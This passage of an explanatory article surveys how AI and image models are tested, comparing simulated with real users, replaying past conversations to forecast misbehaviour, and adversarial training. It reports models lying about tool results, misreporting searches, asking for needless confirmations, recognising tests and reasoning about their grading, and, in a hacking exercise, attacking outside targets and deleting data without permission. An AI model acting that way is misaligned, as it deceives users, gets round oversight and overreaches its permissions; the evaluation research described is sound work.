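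Better generators can reduce the problem. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) attach a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjust that network for each image until the classifier fails. People judged that 79% of the resulting images kept their label, compared with 46% and 29% for two earlier generators. The images' average realism score was 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.44 and 0.39. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and they often disagreed. The 46% is based on only four images, so the ranking of the two earlier generators is uncertain.

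#### Automatic validity checks

Human checks are slow, so developers often use an automatic validator. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested are OOD detectors. Both use an autoencoder trained on the same data as the classifier, and reject any image it reconstructs poorly. They agreed with people on 78% of images overall.

The validators rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers from one generator, although people recognised most of them. The training photographs were in colour, so these images were unfamiliar. A developer who wants OOD test data can't use a filter that rejects unfamiliar inputs. On photographs of everyday objects, the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted patchworks of familiar textures in which people could see no object. Such a validator also can't tell whether a 5 has become a 1, because both are familiar digits.

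*DiffGAN* (2024) describes a method that needs less human checking. Three experts check a sample of the generated images, and the researchers multiply the total by the share of the sample that was valid. If an attack produces 2,000 apparent failures and people find 40 valid ones in a random sample of 100, the best estimate is 800 valid failures, with a 95% range of roughly 600 to 1,000. This corrects the count, but someone still has to find the valid failures before fixing them or training on them.

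### Simulated customers compared with people

A test set can give the wrong failure rate even if every message in it is valid. Suppose the assistant misses 2% of ordinary messages and 30% of very formal ones. If half the test messages are very formal, its failure rate on the test will be 16%, but if only 5% of real messages are, its failure rate with customers will be 3.4%. The shop has to compare its generated messages with those from real customers to find out whether the proportions are right.

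Researchers have made this comparison most carefully for simulated users, which are language models that play the customer through a whole conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves customers of an airline and a shop. They gave its 165 tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulators, all of whom dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike. These are the figures for GPT-4o in the role of the customer:

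| Share of the customer's turns that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain polite phrases | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, whereas people often began with a vague request. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators were more likely to try politely to work around it.

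Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour by comparing the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives $100\times30.6/64.3\approx48$. The overall index averages such scores with measures of how well the simulator matches people's success rates and their opinions of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

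The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulated customer is more realistic.

These rates come from an automatic check of the final database, and the participants often disagreed with it. Of the conversations that failed the check, they considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Having a model rate the conversations instead didn't solve this, as GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale.

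#### Differences between groups of people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate on the benchmark's 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies that tested the same agent with different simulators could easily conclude, wrongly, that one had a better agent.

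For the comparison with people, they chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts. They measured the mismatch with a calibration error,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. The absolute values stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling. With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% that the choice of tasks built into the simulated results, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0%.

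Some of the mismatch on the hardest tasks is probably chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and the task will then look impossible. That can't explain why the simulator's predictions suited some groups better than others:

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
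| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, a statistically significant difference. The gap reached 19 points among people over 55, though that group included only 22 speakers of the African American dialect. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer would not have revealed any of these differences.

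The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. For the human failures, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. The human customers misunderstood instructions or carried out only part of them. A shop that relied on simulations might spend its time correcting the agent's actions instead of improving how it handles confused customers.

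### Measuring and narrowing the gap

Average rates of politeness can match even if the mix of customers is wrong. A simulator that is mildly polite to everyone could have the same average as a population of very polite and very curt people. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compare whole distributions:

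1. Take 5,000 real conversations with AI assistants about coding, and another 5,000 about writing.
2. Use a language model to work out what each user wanted, and give that goal to a simulator, which holds its own conversation with an assistant.
3. Use a language model to describe how the user behaves in every real and simulated conversation, including how they make requests, give background and respond to answers.
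4. Convert the descriptions into lists of numbers and sort them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
5. Compare the share of real and simulated conversations in each cluster.

Clusters of mostly real conversations show behaviours that the simulator misses, and clusters of mostly simulated ones show behaviours that it invents. When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated a coding user, the behaviours it missed included terse messages and blunt orders, and those it invented included effusive thanks and formal greetings. It did reproduce some less agreeable behaviour, such as rejecting a proposed solution.

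The overall gap is measured as a divergence, which is zero if the two groups being compared have equal shares in every cluster. For coding, the divergence was 0.028 between two sets of real users and 0.246 between real users and the closest of the 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For writing, it was 0.020 between real users and 0.411 for the closest simulator. Some of this gap may be due to the assistant rather than the simulator, because the simulated users all talked to a recent Qwen model while the real users had talked to other assistants, and people behave differently when they get different answers.

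Mehri and colleagues narrowed the gap by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. This helps when each simulator covers behaviour that the other lacks. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the coding gap from 0.246 to 0.226, which removes about 9% of the excess over the gap between real users. Mixing two simulators with similar behaviour gave a worse result than using the better one alone. Many simulators are similar to each other, so an agent that does well with five of them may have faced nearly the same customer behaviour each time.

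Prompting has had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues told simulators to be less polite, the calibration error fell for the groups with the worst match. Zhou and colleagues wrote a fuller description of how people behave, based on their own findings, and tried it as a prompt on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The best simulator also depends on the task and the measure. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, matched real coding users almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but its index on tau-bench was 46.9, far below those of the leading simulators. So the shop can't pick a simulator from a published ranking and assume it will behave like people who buy kettles.

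### The case for simulators

Simulated customers are cheap, are available before a product has any real ones, and let a developer repeat the same test after every change to the assistant. A shop with records of real customers could replay those conversations, but the shop's phone line is new and has no records. Paid participants are also an imperfect standard, because the people in both tau-bench studies were acting out instructions. Someone whose own kettle was leaking might be less patient.

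Simulators are also more useful for finding faults than for estimating how common they are. If the assistant misses a clear refund request from an implausibly polite customer, the fault is real, but the failure rate is much harder to interpret. People sometimes succeeded on tasks where the simulated customer never had, so the success rate with an easy simulated customer isn't an upper limit on the rate with real customers.

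Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This would work well if the simulators' error is about the same for every agent, but an agent trained with polite, well-organised customers could benefit more from such customers than other agents do. Both studies with human participants used a single agent, so they don't show whether people and simulators would rank agents in the same order.

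## Do failures found by attacks predict failures in real use?

An attack can reveal a fault in a model but not how often users will encounter it. If a test's mix of messages is unrealistic, it can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the shop is choosing between two models for its assistant. Out of every 100,000 messages, 1,000 are ordinary refund requests and one comes from a customer whose kettle gave them an electric shock.

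| | Messages per 100,000 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on refund requests | 1,000 | 2% | 4% |
| Failure rate on shock reports | 1 | 20% | 2% |
| Failure rate on a test with equal numbers of each | | 11% | 3% |
| Expected failures per 100,000 real messages | | about 20 | about 40 |

The test makes A look much worse, but B fails twice as often in real traffic, meaning the messages that the system receives in use. If $n_k$ is the number of messages of kind $k$ and $f_k$ is the failure rate on them, the expected number of failures is

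$$\sum_k n_k f_k.$$

The test set replaces 1,000 and 1 with equal numbers. A search for failures distorts the estimate further by picking the messages of each kind that the model handles worst, which raises $f_k$.

The shop might still prefer B. Per 100,000 messages, choosing A avoids 20 missed refund requests but adds 0.18 missed shock reports, so B is the better choice if missing a shock report does more than about 111 times as much harm as missing a refund request.

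The same mismatch appears in data from OpenAI, which tests new models on "challenging prompts", real prompts chosen because earlier models answered them badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the results with ordinary ChatGPT use. GPT-5 gave disallowed answers to 11.4% of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime and 5.4% of those about sexual content. In ordinary use, disallowed answers about sexual content were more than twice as common as those about non-violent crime, at 69.4 per 100,000 replies compared with 31.0. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that error rates on challenging prompts don't represent average traffic.

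### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to forecast these rates before release with a method they call Deployment Simulation:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
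4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have a language model apply it to every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour included disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool.

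Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered them publicly before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before it first looked at the production results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest check is whether a method correctly predicts if a behaviour will become more or less common with a new model. The researchers compared replay with challenging prompts on the nine kinds of disallowed content that had such prompts, across three releases, which gave 27 cases. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was correct in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7.

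Much of the gap between 12 and 7 comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. The challenging prompts produced no extremism failures in any model, so they could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Replay got all three cases right, but on very little data. For example, its estimate for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of roughly one reply in a sample of about 200,000 conversations. Without extremism, the scores are 9 of 10 for replay and 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4.

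Replay can also forecast the rate itself. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a factor, so a forecast of 5 or 20 when the true rate is 10 is off by a factor of 2 either way. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. Some forecasts were much worse, as these figures for GPT-5.4 show:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
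|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast suggested that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

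A developer could also assume that every rate will stay the same. The researchers predicted that replay would beat this assumption, and it didn't. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of flagged replies. Replay scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average (p = 0.66). Its forecast was closer to the real rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

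Replay did better against forecasts based on the challenging prompts. For each category, the researchers used earlier models to estimate how scores on those prompts related to real rates, then applied that relationship to GPT-5.4. Replay was more accurate for 6 of the 9 categories (p = 0.047), down from 8 before the researchers corrected a mistake that had made the rival forecasts too weak. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count the final result as confirmation.

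### Changed prompts and the replay environment

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

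$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{changed prompts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay environment}}.$$

The errors can partly cancel. If changed prompts raise a forecast to 1.5 times the true rate and the environment halves it, the forecast ends up at 0.75 times the true rate, which is closer than either error alone would leave it.

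The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. According to the GPT-5.6 card, when OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But the method had changed so much by then that the company couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

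Changed prompts are a natural shift, and the shift between these two releases seems to have been mild. That is somewhat reassuring for a developer replacing one chatbot with a slightly better one, but it is little evidence of what will happen on the shop's phone line, where customers will speak instead of type.

The environment is harder to reproduce for coding agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the original files and a record of the original session. To check realism, a judge model compares a real session with a simulated one and picks the one it rates as real. At first it wrongly picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator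 had all the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

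That is a fairly good result for conversations that were two or three years old and often trivial. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and that 3% consisted only of a greeting. Replaying the conversations still produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the model in the original chats did not show this behaviour. People seldom asked chatbots to use tools or do long tasks in 2023, and the method did badly on behaviours connected with such work. Its errors there were about 37 times as large as for other behaviours.

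Sheahan and Carroll also compared replay with a test designed to provoke failures. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations meant to elicit serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

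This is the best evidence here that provoked failures can predict ordinary ones, at least for judging which model is better overall. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree. The same general tendency may shape a model's behaviour both in ordinary chats and under pressure. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly count common faults, such as making things up, and then the agreement is weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. Both measures also show similar trends over time, so some of the agreement may reflect steady improvement from older models to newer ones. Whatever the reason, a ranking doesn't provide the failure rate, which the shop needs to decide how many staff should check the assistant's work.

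### Models that recognise tests

A test can also give misleading results if the model recognises it and behaves differently. OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched its written reasoning for "metagaming", or thinking about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

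| Source of the conversation | Labelled as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| Ordinary coding and question-answering tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–29.1% |

The model seems to have relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations that it labelled as tests came from users trying out the chatbot or doing homework. The low rates for replay are unsurprising because real people wrote the messages.

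The labels show what a model can work out when asked. Metagaming is closer to showing what it notices unprompted, but a monitor can find it only if the model writes it down. Rates also varied widely between tests of the same general type. Among the tests for scheming, metagaming appeared in no answers to some and in 96% of answers to one about sabotaging a safety evaluation. A developer who wants to keep a stress test therefore has reason to measure recognition for each test separately.

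Replays have become easier for coding agents to recognize as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. In the replay, Astra had 34 actions flagged as serious, such as deleting data without permission, and Sol had 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion of a test doesn't explain the difference. Metagaming was about equally common in the replay and in real use.

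### What replay misses

Replay samples conversations at random, so it tends to miss rare failures. OpenAI says that in its experiments, replay could not practically detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Old conversations also can't include uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can book travel or control a computer, people will ask it for things they never asked its predecessor to do. Williams and colleagues write that their results shouldn't count as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

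Attackers are a special case of this, because the old conversations contain only the attacks that people tried on the old model. Someone may attack the new model with a better method. Replay also keeps the user's side of the conversation fixed, so it can't represent attackers who adapt to the model's replies. A low rate of harmful answers in replay therefore predicts a low rate only for roughly the current mix of users, and a single determined new user could make that prediction wrong.

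In the replay of ordinary coding tasks, 0.063% of Astra's sessions had a serious flag. Its system card also describes a more targeted test, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, including trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

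Staff at a software company would rarely put a model in that position, so replaying their work would probably never have revealed the behaviour. But the 12% figure can't be used to forecast real use, because nobody knows how often such a situation will arise. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

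### Using attacks and replay together

After an attack finds a fault, replaying real messages can help estimate how many people it affects. Suppose an attack shows that the shop's assistant mistakes "put the money back on my card" for a question about payment. The shop can run last month's messages through the assistant and count how many refund requests it misses for this reason. The fault can wait if it causes three missed requests a month, but not if it causes three hundred.

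Replaying conversations can also reveal a behaviour that developers can then attack, by searching for the prompts that make it most frequent or most harmful. Nobody had a test for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so it doesn't show how well the audit finds rarer surprises.

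For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. If the shop replays 100,000 random messages, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a shock report. If it tests each model on 1,000 refund requests and 1,000 shock reports, it can estimate both failure rates fairly precisely. It then multiplies each rate by the number of such messages per 100,000 in real use, which for model A gives $1{,}000\times0.02+1\times0.20=20.2$ failures. This weighting corrects the wrong ranking that the equal test set gave at the start.

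The correction works only if the shop knows how common each kind of message is and the 1,000 shock reports are typical of what customers would write. The shop has too few real reports, so it would have to generate most of them, perhaps with simulated users, whose habits differ from those of real customers. If the wording came from an attack, the 20% figure would be too high even if the shop weighted the two kinds of message correctly.

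## Does training on attack-generated inputs help with natural shifts?

Failures that give a poor estimate of a model's error rate could still be good training examples. If an attack finds twenty ways of asking for a refund that the shop's assistant misses, the shop can train the assistant on them and hope it also improves on wordings the attack never tried. This training has helped with some natural shifts but not others. On images, it has helped most with changes in style and texture and has done little for ordinary photographs from a new source. It can also make a model rely more on spurious features.

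Most of the controlled experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used models far smaller than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of how training on attack-generated inputs works than of how much a current model would gain from it.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model may do better on shifted data only because it does better on everything. To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared each model with a trend. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Among the 78 classifiers with ordinary training, accuracy on the standard test closely predicted accuracy on most of the shifted tests. Write $a$ for a model's accuracy on the standard test, $s$ for its accuracy on a shifted test, and $\beta(a)$ for the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. Then

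$$\text{effective robustness}=s-\beta(a),\qquad \text{relative robustness}=s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}}.$$

Suppose a classifier scores 76% on the standard test and 64% on the shifted one, exactly on the trend. After adversarial training it scores 70% and 60%, while the trend predicts 57% on the shifted test. Its effective robustness is +3 points, but its relative robustness is −4, so the original classifier is still the better choice for the shifted images. A useful method needs both numbers to be positive.

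### Training on attacked and ordinary images together

Plain adversarial training starts at a disadvantage because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images so much. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a mid-sized classifier only on attacked images. Its ImageNet accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. They suspected that attacked and ordinary images follow different distributions, and that a network learns badly when it treats them as one.

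Their method, AdvProp, changes the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of images. If a batch mixes both kinds of image, the average suits neither. AdvProp gives the network a second set of these layers and trains it as follows:

1. Take a batch of ordinary images and attack them, using the second set of layers.
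2. Run the ordinary images through the first set and the attacked images through the second.
3. Update the rest of the network, which both kinds of image share, to reduce the total loss.
4. After training, discard the second set.

The two kinds of image seem to need different treatment. When Xie and colleagues sent ordinary test images through the second set of layers, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7% for the smallest network and from 85.2% to 83.3% for the largest.

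The networks were EfficientNets, a family of classifiers ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. One test set was ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

| Network | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, AdvProp | ImageNet-A, ordinary training | ImageNet-A, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 29.4% | 34.4% |
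| B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 37.7% | 44.7% |

Most of AdvProp's seven-point gain on the natural photographs in ImageNet-A probably reflects higher accuracy in general, so it is weaker evidence for training on attacks than its size suggests. Scores on ImageNet-A rise steeply with ordinary accuracy. The ordinary B7 network scores 0.8 points higher than the ordinary B5 on ImageNet and 8.3 points higher on ImageNet-A. At that rate, the 0.7 points that AdvProp adds to B7 on ImageNet would correspond to about 7.3 points on ImageNet-A, and the actual gain was 7.0. Taori and colleagues saw the same steep slope across their classifiers. AdvProp therefore has high relative robustness here but effective robustness close to zero.

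On artificially altered images, AdvProp did better than its ImageNet accuracy alone would explain. The B5 network trained with AdvProp was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary B7 network, but it recognised more images whose texture a program had replaced (24.4% compared with 21.8%) and had a lower error score on images with added noise, blur and similar damage (56.2 compared with 59.4).

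The method takes much more compute than ordinary training because every attack requires several extra passes through the network. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that the original version uses seven times as much. Cutting the original version's training to match the compute of ordinary training lowered its accuracy from 77.0% to 66.8%. The paper's faster version reached 76.5%.

Pyramid adversarial training, a later method from Herrmann and colleagues, adds up changes at several scales, so the attack can alter large areas of an image as well as single pixels. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports that this raised ordinary accuracy on vision transformers by 0.62 points, while a version that learns a single pattern and adds it to every image raised it by up to 1.97 points and trained faster. With a different set of standard image augmentations, the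 single pattern gained less than half a point. The single pattern's larger gain is interesting because a pattern common to all images is closer to a distribution shift than a separate attack on each one, but these figures measure accuracy on familiar data rather than shifted data.

### A theoretical reason to expect gains

The link between attacks and Wasserstein distance gives a reason to expect some transfer. If no small change to an input can raise the loss much, then no distribution that the small changes produce can raise the average loss much either. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, turn this into a bound. Suppose that, averaged over $n$ training examples, the worst change of size up to $2r$ alters the loss by at most $\epsilon$. Then for every distribution that moves each input by at most $r$, the expected loss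 exceeds the training loss by no more than

$$\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ is the number of values in an input, and $D$ is the largest total difference between two inputs.

Adversarial training reduces the first term. The second accounts for the limited number of training examples, and it is enormous for images. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so if each lies between 0 and 1, $D$ can be as large as 3,072. With $r=8/255$, a common limit for attacks on such images, $2D/r^2$ is about six million. No dataset has enough examples to offset a number that large, so the theorem explains why adversarial training might help with nearby shifts but guarantees nothing about a real classifier.

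Yi and colleagues also point out that the bound guarantees nothing when the shift is very large. A cartoon, for example, differs from a photograph in most of its pixels. Their own image experiments used a smaller shift, from clean photographs to artificially corrupted ones, and they report that adversarial training helped there and on several shifted text tasks. By this theory, the shop could expect adversarial training to help more with typing errors than with transcripts from its new phone line.

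### Results on natural images

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to attacks barely predicted robustness to natural shifts. One of their test sets was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. The correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05 for robustness to attacks and 0.24 for robustness to artificial noise, blur and weather. Training on extra data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

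Results on video were more mixed. Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring frames that look alike to people and scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst. Of their natural tests, this one is the most like an attack. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection of videos and 4.9 on another. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that, among models based on ResNet-50, they did worse on these tests than ordinarily trained models, with relative robustness averaging −8.5 and −0.7 points.

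Pictures in new styles are the main exception. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their study, one adversarially trained model with extra layers for removing noise passed both tests, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. An AdvProp model had an effective robustness of 7.5.

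That success depends on the model. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found that it recognised fewer renditions than the ordinary one:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| Adversarial | 74.9% | 31.4% |
| Random speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% |
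| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |

Adversarial training narrowed the accuracy gap between photographs and renditions from 56.0 points to 43.5, but only because accuracy fell on both and fell more on photographs. Reporting only the gap would therefore wrongly suggest that adversarial training had helped.

The methods that worked best here change images at random instead of searching for failures. AugMix combines simple image operations at random, and DeepAugment passes each image through another network with randomly perturbed weights. Random transformations also beat a search over pixels in the earlier comparison by Zheng and colleagues.

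Hendrycks and colleagues also found that every method that helped with simulated damage such as blur helped with 1,000 blurry photographs from the web. They present this as evidence against the claim that gains on artificial changes don't carry over to natural ones. But their results on photographs of shop fronts support that claim. A classifier trained on shops in North America had an error rate of 27.2% there and 56.7% in France. Four kinds of augmentation left the French error rate between 55.4% and 59.3%.

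The two papers differ more on which shifts matter than on the facts. A likely explanation for the pattern is that ordinary classifiers depend heavily on texture, which both pixel attacks and random distortions disturb, so training on either makes a classifier rely more on shape. This helps it recognize a lighthouse in a cartoon or a blurred photograph, but doesn't teach it what a pharmacy in France looks like.

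### Questions written to fool a model

People, instead of an algorithm, can search for inputs that fool a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether such inputs make better training data. They asked 741 paid workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and mark the answers. Some workers earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT, an early language model, and others for each that fooled ELECTRA, a similar model. A third group wrote ordinary questions with no model to fool. The researchers assigned workers to groups at random and gave every group the same passages, so differences between the datasets should come from the attempt to fool a model.

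The researchers built three training sets. The first contained 11,300 successful questions from the BERT group. The second contained the same number, drawn from all of that group's attempts, successful or not. The third came from the ordinary questions, matching the number of questions per passage. The researchers trained several models on each set. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a third language model, gave exactly the right answer.

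| Test set | Trained on successful attempts | Trained on any attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Questions written to fool BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| DROP (numerical reasoning) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
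| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |

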